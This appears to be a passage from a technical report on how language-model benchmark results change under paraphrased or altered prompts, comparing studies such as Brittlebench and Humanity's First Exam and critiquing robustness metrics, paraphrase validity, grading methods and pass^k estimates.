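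The two highest figures in the paper's main results, 23.3% on SimpleQA and 47.6% on GSM8K, both come from its smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. With its reasoning mode turned on, that model changed label on 28.4% of SimpleQA questions. The GSM8K figure is uncertain. The paper's appendix splits conflicting labels by whether the model got the original question right, and for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K those figures combine to about 65%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

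On the factual benchmarks, many of the label changes don't involve a correct answer. Qwen3-1.7B answered only 2.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly under any wording, so nearly all of its conflicting labels were switches between answering wrongly and declining to answer. On TruthfulQA, the paper's detailed figures imply that about 11% of questions switched between correct and not correct, roughly half of the 23.1% that changed label. Users might well care whether a model guesses or declines, but that is a different problem from losing a correct answer.

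### How far altered meaning could explain the results

Five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and judged whether the two asked exactly the same thing. They agreed with the automatic filters on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, 94.6% from MATH-500, 96.9% from SimpleQA and 98.0% from TruthfulQA. If all these pairs had passed the filters, as the paper's discussion suggests, roughly 2% to 8% of the accepted paraphrases changed the question's meaning.

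Even if each paraphrase is unlikely to alter the meaning, a whole set is much more likely to contain one that does. If each of $k$ paraphrases independently has a probability $e$ of altering the meaning, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-e)^k$.

| Error rate per paraphrase | 3 paraphrases | 5 paraphrases | 8 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 34% |
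| 8% | 22% | 34% | 49% |

The GSM8K sets had 8.44 paraphrases on average. At the 7.6% error rate implied by the annotators' judgments, nearly half of those sets would contain at least one paraphrase that changed the question's meaning. Such a paraphrase doesn't always produce a conflicting label, because the correct answer may stay the same or the model may be wrong either way. But GPT-4.1 had conflicting labels in only 15% of its GSM8K sets, so these paraphrases could account for all of the conflicts.

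The drops in accuracy could also be due to paraphrases that changed the correct answer. On GSM8K, accuracy across all wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than on the originals for all 13 models, strong or weak. If 5% of the wordings had a different correct answer, a perfectly robust model with 94% accuracy would lose about 4.7 points, close to the 4.3 that GPT-4.1 lost. On MATH-500, the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, with reasoning turned on, got every original question right and about 97% of all wordings. The 3% they got wrong is less than the 5.4% of pairs on which the annotators disagreed with the filters. This doesn't prove that the models were robust, but the study can't rule it out.

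Paraphrase errors should affect the share of changed labels much less, because one bad paraphrase rarely changes the most common label. If each of five paraphrases independently had a 5% chance of changing the question's meaning, at least three would do so only about 0.1% of the time. Faghih and colleagues tested this measure on GSM8K by adding a second judge and keeping only the paraphrases that both judges accepted.

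| | GPT-4.1-mini alone | With GPT-5.4-mini | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases per question | 8.44 | 4.37 | 7.30 |
| Changed label, GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 2.18% | 1.35% |
| Changed label, GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 2.67% | 1.98% |
| Changed label, Qwen3-32B | 4.12% | 2.69% | 2.91% |
| Changed label, Qwen3-0.6B | 17.70% | 19.15% | 18.78% |

They conclude that the stricter checks leave the pattern unchanged, which is true for the weakest models. For the strongest, however, a quarter to a half of the changed labels disappeared in most of these comparisons. Errors in meaning therefore probably cluster in certain questions, such as ambiguous ones that most paraphrases narrow to the same reading. The smaller sets may also explain some of the difference.

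Of the two extra judges, GPT-5 rejected about 14% of the paraphrases that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted as the same question, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected 48%. Human agreement rose to about 97.7% with stricter judging. At the remaining error rate of about 2.3%, 10% to 16% of the sets would still contain an altered question.

### Error rates in other collections of paraphrases

The choice of paraphrasing model can matter more than any of these thresholds. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, had three models reword its questions and checked 50 paraphrases from each by hand. The paraphrases kept the original meaning 96% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B, 78% for Qwen3 4B and 62% for Gemma 3 27B. At least 94% of each model's paraphrases were fluent, so checking fluency alone would have shown little difference between the models. At Gemma's error rate, 91% of sets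 of five paraphrases would contain at least one that changed the meaning.

Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, found an easy way to catch some of these errors. They flag a paraphrase for inspection if most models in a panel answer the original correctly but fail the paraphrase. In their own collection of reworded theorems, human annotators found that 7 of 15 paraphrases of one type were wrong, and the method flagged all seven. The typical error turned a one-way statement into a two-way one. For example, the true statement "if a number is divisible by 4, it is even" might become the false statement "a number is even exactly when it is divisible by 4", which a model would be right to reject.

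They then applied the method to MathCheck, a published benchmark, and found four faulty paraphrases among its 129 groups. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second to fourth among four models, because its answers to them had matched the faulty answer key. The models' scores were also close enough for these few removals to change the ranking.

The method misses a paraphrase that changes the question's meaning if the correct answer still matches the key. It can also flag a faithful paraphrase because most models fail on its difficult wording, and discarding that paraphrase removes evidence of the weakness a robustness test is meant to detect. A person therefore has to read the flagged paraphrases before anyone deletes them.

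### Separating the effect of wording from chance

Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding, which gives one answer per wording. They argue that any differences must then come from the model and not from random sampling. But this method doesn't measure how often the model's answer to the same wording would change at an ordinary temperature.

Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time under sampling, whatever the wording. With deterministic decoding, small differences between prompts could still lead it into different lines of reasoning, much as a new random seed would. If nine wordings behaved like independent draws, they would produce a mix of right and wrong answers 99% of the time. A researcher would conclude that the model was sensitive to wording, when in fact its answers vary under sampling and no wording works better than another.

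Thomas and Thomas ran the missing control for chance by collecting eight answers to every wording at a temperature of 0.7. They called a change systematic if the model got the reworded theorem right in at most a quarter of its runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had at least one systematic change on 35.4% of the theorems it had answered correctly in their original form. Including borderline cases raised this only to 37.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 10.6% and 12.8%. Chance therefore explained very little of the effect in these two models.

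That result comes from 50 theorems and true-or-false answers, which leave little room for randomness. A long solution to a mathematics problem has many points where sampling can alter the steps that follow, so chance may explain more of the changes on GSM8K.

*Compared to What?* (2026) tests whether a particular change to a medical prompt affects the answers more than rerunning the unchanged prompt does, then whether it affects them more than a harmless paraphrase does. Some changes passed the first test but not the second. Without the second test, a researcher might have attributed an effect to a specific change, such as a more uncertain tone, when any rewording would have had the same effect.

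### Thirty-four models on reworded multiple-choice questions

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* covers far more models and questions but checks meaning less carefully. GPT-4o-mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, models gave two or more different answers to 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, five scored about the same and one scored higher.

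The rankings changed much less. On every benchmark, Kendall's τ between the original ranking and the ranking on paraphrases was above 0.9. But the models' average accuracies ranged from 24% to 87%, so a loss of a few points would rarely change the order. Even a τ of 0.9 leaves about 28 of the 561 pairs of models in reverse order if there are no ties. The reversed pairs are probably models with similar scores, which are often the ones a buyer or developer wants to compare.

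Six models had nearly identical accuracies of 22% to 27% on each benchmark, as they would if they chose the same option number every time. Answering that way would make them perfectly consistent, which helps explain why consistency fell as accuracy rose among models of up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51) but rose with accuracy among larger models (0.79).

The study's evidence for the quality of its paraphrases is indirect. The researchers cite the steady fall in consistency as paraphrases are added, and an average accuracy of 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. Faulty paraphrases would produce the same pattern if they were equally common in every position. The researchers also instructed GPT-4o-mini to complete sentence fragments. On HellaSwag, where models choose the best continuation of a passage, this could change which continuation fits. They left manual checks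 to future work.

### When the grading is too rigid

Scoring software may fail to recognize a correct answer even when the paraphrased prompt keeps the original meaning. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates changed the instructions and layout but not the questions.

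They compared a rigid grading method with grading by another language model, which checked whether each reply matched the reference answer. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the rigid method took the most probable answer option as the model's answer, without having it write a full reply. This can fail when a template calls for a reply like "I have chosen option B", because the most probable first word is then "I" and the probabilities of the letters mean little at that point. On NarrativeQA, which contains questions about stories, the rigid method counted matching words, so "fifty years" got only half credit when the reference answer was "50 years".

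On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid grading, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so rigid grading was probably not measuring the model's knowledge under some templates.

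Rankings also became steadier. For the same four open models, the average Spearman correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH, where the software already recognized equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either method. Poor matching therefore causes the problem, and a carefully written program can avoid it as well as a language model can. Sclar and colleagues had seen a milder version of this effect in their tests, where probabilities gave steadier scores than text matching.

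Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model for each benchmark. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA. They take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact, yet the other 27% of questions were graded right under some templates and wrong under others. A few of these differences may be grading errors, but the annotators agreed closely (a Fleiss' κ of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

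These findings don't contradict the Maryland study, since overall accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. Rigid grading is unlikely to explain the Maryland results in mathematics, because Faghih and colleagues treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. It is a more serious concern for the study of 34 models, which read each answer from the single most probable token. But that study used the same answer format throughout, so its scoring was less likely to fail under only some wordings.

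Whether a formatting failure should count against a model depends on how the model is used. A person understands "fifty years" as well as "50 years", but a program that expects a number may stop working, so the rigid score is more relevant to its developer.

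## Brittlebench and its challengers: is robustness distinct from accuracy?

Even with faithful paraphrases and sensible grading, a robustness metric may add little information beyond accuracy. Two research groups have reached nearly opposite conclusions. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Brittlebench*, a study led from Meta, that average performance can't show how robust a model is. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that it mostly can, and that researchers could spend less effort measuring robustness.

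### How Brittlebench scores brittleness

Brittlebench makes 15 kinds of changes to the prompts of existing benchmarks. Six alter words or spacing: typos, missing minor words such as "of", merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation and runs of extra spaces. Three pad the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end. Three add text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase. In the last three, GPT-4o paraphrases the prompt by changing the vocabulary, the sentence structure or any part of the prompt.

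Romanou and colleagues applied these changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. They tested six open models from the Llama and Qwen families and two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Newer versions have since replaced both commercial models.

The score starts from a grid of right (1) and wrong (0) answers, with one row per item and one column per version of the prompt. Let $p_i$ be the share of versions under which the model gets item $i$ right. The variance of all the zeros and ones then splits into two parts:

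$$\text{item part} = \text{Var}(p_i), \qquad \text{prompt part} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total. Items the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to the prompt part, and items it gets right half the time add the most. For a model's overall score, each part is summed over all benchmarks before the division.

Here is the calculation for an invented model with five items and four versions of each prompt.

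| Item | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | $p_i$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

Average accuracy is 65%, so the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275. The prompt part is (0.1875 + 0.25)/5, or 0.0875, which gives a brittleness score of 38%.

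Suppose a better model has the same results on the first four items but always gets item 5 right. Its accuracy is 85%. The variance due to prompts is still 0.0875, but the total variance falls to 0.1275, so the brittleness score rises to 69%. Both models change their answers on the same items under the same prompts, and the second scores as far more brittle only because there is no item that it always gets wrong.

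So the score depends on accuracy, and in a way that can penalize improvement. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance is prompt variance. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models are now about equally competent at these tasks and differ mainly in their sensitivity to prompts. But guessing could produce the same result. A model that guessed on every item would score close to 100%, because none of its successes would be stable. On GPQA, where the questions are very hard, guessing seems at least as likely as saturation to explain the weaker models' scores.

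The score also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, as the paper acknowledges. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) reports the same objection to metrics based on how much accuracy varies across prompts.

A more serious limitation is that Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so the prompt part includes any variation between runs of the same prompt. They therefore call it an upper bound on the effect of the prompts. They assume that the excess is small because decoding was close to deterministic, but they can't check this without repeated runs. In Messing's MMLU experiment, which used three temperatures, variation between runs was substantial.

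### Typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

The table shows each model's average accuracy on the original prompts and how many percentage points it lost under the most harmful change in each group.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Words and spacing | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
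| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of about 21%, comes from the last row. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. Part of that loss may come from formatting, since the scoring software accepted only an option letter inside a special answer tag. When the prompts in quotation marks also contained worked examples, the model scored 10.7%. Guessing would have scored 20% to 25%, so the model must often have failed to answer in the required format.

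Typos lowered every model's accuracy, by 4.3 to 9.3 points. Paraphrases lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5, and slightly raised it for the two Llama 3.1 models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may handle paraphrases well, or that GPT-4o's rewording made the questions more standard and therefore easier. The strength of the changes also matters, since the default setting gave every word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most people make. And the worst of six changes to words and spacing will tend to look worse than the worst of three paraphrases.

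Most of the changes probably kept the questions answerable. For the four riskiest kinds, including typos and deleted words, a language model judge flagged only five of 2,400 examples (0.2%) as having lost crucial information. Three human experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94% of the time. Since the judge flagged so few examples, most of the disagreements were presumably cases where the experts saw a problem that the judge did not flag. An error rate of several percent would matter because the losses from typos are about the same size.

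The changes to words and spacing lowered scores even more on programming tasks. Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the damage into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs wouldn't run. It is debatable whether that shows a lack of robustness, because a programmer given a misspelled variable name might also copy it.

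A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but swapping two neighboring models is enough to count as a change. For typos, the average Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, about what three such swaps would produce. The study didn't repeat its runs, so it can't show how often the ranking would have changed with the same prompts.

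Prompt changes accounted for about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. If a model has 75% accuracy and the share is one half, two randomly chosen versions of a prompt will produce one right answer and one wrong answer on about 19% of items. These shares apply only to this set of changes, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a more aggressive set would automatically raise them.

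They also tested whether written reasoning helps, using Claude Opus 4.5 and three of the most harmful changes to words and spacing. Reasoning made the model slightly more robust, reducing the accuracy lost to these changes from 2.79 points to 2.38. It also raised accuracy on the original prompts from 92.0% to 93.0%. This analysis left out questions where the software couldn't extract an answer.

### Ashury-Tahan and colleagues: robustness follows mastery

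Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that most robustness studies use only hard tasks, so they miss what happens once a model has mastered a task. They chose six datasets, from the easiest, IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, to the hardest, GPQA. Nine open models answered 100 items from each dataset under 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases, two or four worked examples, three kinds of random noise and two temperatures. This produced about 130,000 answers.

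A model counted as robust on an item only if its 24 answers were all the same, whether right or wrong. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure. Each extra point of accuracy went with an extra 1.05 points of robustness.

From this they conclude that robustness comes mainly from competence at a particular task and only slightly from the model's general properties, so it should improve without special effort as models master more tasks. They also suggest that very high accuracy can be a sign that a model is ready for use on a task, even where consistency is critical.

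The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. No model in Brittlebench averaged above 82%, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also found plenty of inconsistency at that level. The studies differ on whether a separate robustness score adds information to accuracy.

### How much agreement accuracy forces

Some of the correlation between accuracy and robustness is arithmetic, because items that a model gets right under every configuration raise both. High accuracy also guarantees some agreement across configurations. At 97% accuracy over 24 configurations, a model gives 0.72 wrong answers per item on average. Even if every wrong answer fell on a different item, the model would still get 28% of the items right under all 24 configurations.

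Ashury-Tahan and colleagues anticipated part of this objection with a random baseline. They calculated how often a model would answer consistently if its chance of success in each configuration were independent and equal to its accuracy. For accuracy $a$, this is essentially $a^{24}$, or 48% for a model with 97% accuracy and close to zero for one below 80%. On IMDB, the baseline was 33% to 54%, while the models' actual robustness was 81% to 94%. Robustness exceeded the baseline by an average of 43.4 points on IMDB and 62.9 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

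These large gaps are measured against a baseline that is easy to beat because it treats every item as equally hard. Suppose a model always gets 94% of the items right and has a 50% chance of getting each of the others right on any attempt. Its accuracy is 97% and about 94% of its items are consistent, which is 46 points above the baseline, even though it is as unstable as possible on the items it finds difficult. If tasks differed only in their share of these 50% items, accuracy would predict robustness perfectly, and we could learn nothing from the correlation about how models react to rewording.

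Beating the baseline shows that errors cluster on certain items, which Brittlebench measures as the item part. Prompts could still have a substantial effect on the remaining items.

The 92.4% figure also comes mostly from comparing easy tasks with hard ones. In the accuracies that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report, about 87% of the variance is between datasets and 13% is between models on the same dataset. A buyer usually has to choose among several models for one task, and the regression is much weaker evidence for that choice than it looks.

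They reanalyzed ToRR, a benchmark of ten sets of questions about tables, and found a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness at the dataset level. They also list scores for 14 models on two of the sets. Across models, the correlation is 0.98 on WikiTableQuestions but −0.11 on FinQA, which is about financial reports. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the FinQA correlation is 0.61. That model got only 4% of the FinQA questions right but had the highest robustness of all the models, because ToRR's metric subtracts the range of a model's scores on each item from 1. A model that fails an item every time therefore counts as perfectly robust on it.

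### Models with the same accuracy

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report a clear exception to their own rule. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within one point of each other on BoolQ, at about 94%, but the larger model answered 78% of the questions consistently and the smaller one only 56%. Chance is unlikely to explain this 22-point gap, because its standard error with 100 questions is at most about 6.5 points. On MMLU, the larger model was 6 points more accurate and 40 points more robust.

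Both models were about 94% accurate on BoolQ, each giving roughly 144 wrong answers out of 2,400. The smaller model's errors were more scattered, so 44 of the 100 questions received conflicting answers, compared with 22 for the larger model. Judging readiness by accuracy alone would miss this difference. Prompt sensitivity could be the cause, but so could sampling, because the configurations included temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6 and the study ran each configuration only once.

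Brittlebench contains a similar pair, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy on the original prompts was 78.6% and 78.5%. With padding, Claude lost 1.9 points and Qwen3-8B lost 16.5, and the 95% intervals for these losses don't overlap. However, nearly all of the difference comes from quotation marks. Qwen3-8B lost less than 2 points to spaces and line breaks, and the two models lost similar amounts to paraphrases. Qwen3-8B therefore has a specific weakness that Claude lacks, but this doesn't quite make it less robust in general.

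Among the Brittlebench models of roughly similar ability, accuracy on the original prompts is a poor predictor of the average loss. The correlation between the two is −0.85 over all eight models, which seems to support Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, but only −0.30 without Llama 3.1 8B, by far the weakest model.

To compare two models fairly at equal accuracy, a study must give them the same items and prompts and grade them the same way. It should measure the accuracy used for matching on different items or wordings from those used for the robustness score. Otherwise, one lucky set of answers could affect both. If about 70% of answers are consistent and the two models' results are treated as independent, the study needs roughly 330 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the models.

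Neither study ran the most important control, in which each model answers the original prompt as many times as there are variations. This control shows how much a model's answers vary by chance and, unlike the random baseline, accounts for differences in difficulty between items.

### Can a formula remove accuracy?

Another approach is to build a metric that doesn't depend on accuracy in the first place. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried this with 15 models acting as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and they used 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out others with known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the provider allowed it. If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency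 on that task is

$$(2p-1)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$$

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Averaged over tasks, it is 1 minus four times Brittlebench's prompt part, computed over repeated runs instead of different prompts. The two invented models from the grid, which had brittleness scores of 38% and 69%, would both get 0.65.

That avoids one problem, but the metric still depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intend the two to be independent. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency falls from 1 to 0, then returns to 1 if it learns to solve the task every time. On a hard benchmark, where an improving agent may start to solve many tasks only some of the time, real progress can therefore keep consistency low.

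Their measure of prompt robustness is simpler. They divide accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. A fall from 90% to 81% and a fall from 10% to 9% both give 0.9.

They found that overall reliability, which also includes how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled simulated tool failures and altered data formats well, but their sensitivity to paraphrased instructions varied substantially. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

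This is evidence against the idea that robustness automatically improves with performance, although agents that carry out long sequences of actions have many more chances to diverge than models that label film reviews. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their way of separating reliability from capability is subjective and that others are possible.

Plotting a curve avoids having to choose one formula. *CAT* (2025), a framework from IBM, plots accuracy as the required level of consistency rises, and also condenses the curve into a single index. On a similar curve, the first invented model gets 80% of its items right under at least half of the prompts, 60% under at least three-quarters and 40% under all of them. The second gets 100%, 80% and 60%. The second model is therefore better at every level, but both lose 20 percentage points at each step. Neither accuracy nor the brittleness score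 alone shows both of these results.

However robustness is calculated, a difference in robustness between equally accurate models is useful mainly if it improves forecasts of later results. A case later in this report tests this with a competition between industrial agents.

### Questions without a right answer

Accuracy can't serve as a proxy for robustness on questions that have no correct answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, July 2026) compares three sets of factual questions, including MMLU, with three sets of questions about political views and values. It tests models from four families at temperature zero. Its metric is the share of prompt versions that produce an item's most common answer, averaged over items.

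| Type of change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Across all the changes, consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions. The gap was widest for changes to the order of the options and almost disappeared for synonyms. Kamal and colleagues suggest that when a question has no right answer, a model may use the layout as a cue for how to respond. A researcher who asks a model for its political views once, in one format, could easily mistake an effect of the layout for a stable view.

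The figures for option order deserve some caution. After a shuffle, the software has to translate each letter back into the option it stood for, or a model that always chose the same opinion would look inconsistent. The paper describes this step for replaced labels, but for shuffled options it mentions only tracking the correct answer, which opinion questions don't have.

Kamal and colleagues found in statistical tests that the effect of a change depended on both the dataset and the model. Llama and Mistral, for example, were very stable on several factual tests but much less stable when the answer options in opinion questions were reordered. They argue that researchers should report robustness separately for each combination of model, dataset and type of change instead of as one overall score.

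This is consistent with Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' view that a lack of robustness on one task doesn't make a model fragile everywhere. It conflicts with their finding that different changes act as interchangeable noise. In their data, most changes had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, and the significant effects were tiny. But they looked at average accuracy, not individual answers, and they didn't reorder the options.

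Spelling mistakes are among the least harmful changes in this table but among the most harmful in Brittlebench, probably because Kamal and colleagues introduced small typos and Brittlebench introduced many. The metrics also differ, since one records whether the answer stayed the same and the other whether accuracy fell. A claim that models are robust to typos therefore means little unless it includes the number of typos and the metric.

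### Do robustness metrics agree with one another?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared their all-or-nothing measure with two alternatives, the standard deviation of each item's scores and the average relative drop in performance. Both showed the same pattern, with GPQA the least robust dataset and IMDB the most. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of formula, but all three metrics tend to improve with accuracy, and that alone might make them agree across datasets.

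In Brittlebench, two common measures of robustness, accuracy loss and ranking stability, give different results. Typos lowered the accuracy of the six open models by an average of 8.2 points, and line breaks around the prompt lowered it by only 2.4. But line breaks changed the ranking more, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.82 for typos. Typos lowered all six models' accuracy by similar amounts, while line breaks lowered Llama 3.1 70B's by about 8 points and left others unchanged. Hua and colleagues had good reason to report both the spread of each model's accuracy and the stability of the ranking.

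Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, published in August, proposed a metric that looks behind the answer. They hide different combinations of words in a question and record how the model's score for the correct answer changes. From this they calculate how much each combination contributes beyond its parts. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together suggest a beginner, which neither word does alone. If $v$ is the model's score with only the listed words visible, the contribution of the pair is

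$$I = v(\text{green, hand}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither})$$

They repeat the calculation with a slightly different template, such as one with "ANSWER" in place of "Answer", and compare the important contributions. The metric is the average relative change in these contributions. The relative change is 0 if a contribution stays the same and 2 if it changes sign or drops to zero. In one of their examples, the contribution of "lay" and "eggs" moved from 0.624 to 0.608, a relative change of about 0.03. The contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" moved from 0.518 to −0.059, a relative change of 2.

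They computed the metric for 50 open models with five templates. Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. To validate the metric, they compared it with output consistency, the share of items for which a model gives the same answer under every template. Models with lower sensitivity scores tended to be more consistent, as expected if both metrics measure the same thing.

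Accuracy could also explain this agreement. Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and when the prompt contained worked examples, all of which usually raise accuracy too. A stricter check would compare the two metrics among models with the same accuracy.

Qin and colleagues also varied the threshold that decides which contributions count as important. Across 16 settings, the rankings of the 50 models had an average Spearman correlation of 0.99. The ranking evidently doesn't depend on the threshold, but this is a narrower test than repeating the measurement with new questions or templates.

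Their most surprising result is that, in the examples they examined, 60% to 80% of the important contributions were unstable even though the model gave the same answer under both templates. They regard this as hidden fragility that ordinary metrics miss. It could also be harmless, since a model may have several routes to the same answer. To tell which, a study would have to test whether these hidden changes predict which answers will flip under new prompts.

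## Humanity's First Exam: setting the threshold for a reliable answer

Deciding whether to rely on a model that answers 78% of questions consistently requires a threshold, such as how many runs in a row must be correct. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applies a strict threshold to easy questions. The benchmark, released at Google on November 24, 2026, has 544 prompts meant to be simple for people, grouped into 136 families of four related questions. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without tools and with each provider's default sampling settings.

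### From six runs to a score

Pass^k is the chance that all $k$ runs are correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one is, so it rises as $k$ grows. For a single run, both equal ordinary accuracy.

To estimate them from $n$ runs, of which $c$ were correct, Kelly and colleagues consider every possible group of $k$ runs and count the groups that meet the condition:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

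The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ stands for the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. Six runs contain 15 groups of four. If five of the six runs were correct, 5 of the 15 groups contain only correct runs, so pass^4 is 33%.

| Correct runs out of six | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@4 | 0% | 67% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| pass^4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 33% | 100% |

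A simpler estimate of pass^k raises the observed success rate to the power $k$, but it is too high on average. For five correct runs out of six and $k = 4$, it gives 48% instead of 33%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks with 20 runs each, sets out both formulas. For 18 correct runs out of 20 and $k = 8$, the simpler formula gives 43% and the other gives 35%, so "pass^8" scores from two studies may not be comparable.

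The family score multiplies the pass^4 values of a family's four prompts. It estimates the chance that 16 runs, four for each prompt, are all correct. A model that always gets three prompts right and gets the fourth right in five of six runs scores 33%. If it gets the fourth right in only three of six runs, it scores zero.

### A metric from customer service

Pass@k became popular in tests of code generation, where a programmer can run each attempt and keep one that works. A customer can't do that after an agent cancels their flight by mistake. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed pass^k for agents that handle customers' requests. The agents changed orders and flight bookings in a database while talking to a customer played by GPT-4. An attempt succeeded if the database ended up in the one correct state and the agent gave the customer all the required information.

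GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. The simulated customer had the same instructions each time but could word its messages differently, so the score reflects some variation in wording as well as the agent's randomness. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, adopted the metric a few months later. On its hardest version, an agent based on GPT-4o scored 22.2% on a single attempt, but its pass^3 was 8.9%.

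*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formulas assume interchangeable runs, so earlier attempts must not affect later ones. This is easy to ensure for the single questions in Humanity's First Exam, but an agent's database has to be reset before every attempt.

Researchers don't always collect enough runs to use either formula. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which used ten runs of each of 500 tasks, criticizes many studies for reporting only single-attempt accuracy, often from one run.

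### Where the failures cluster

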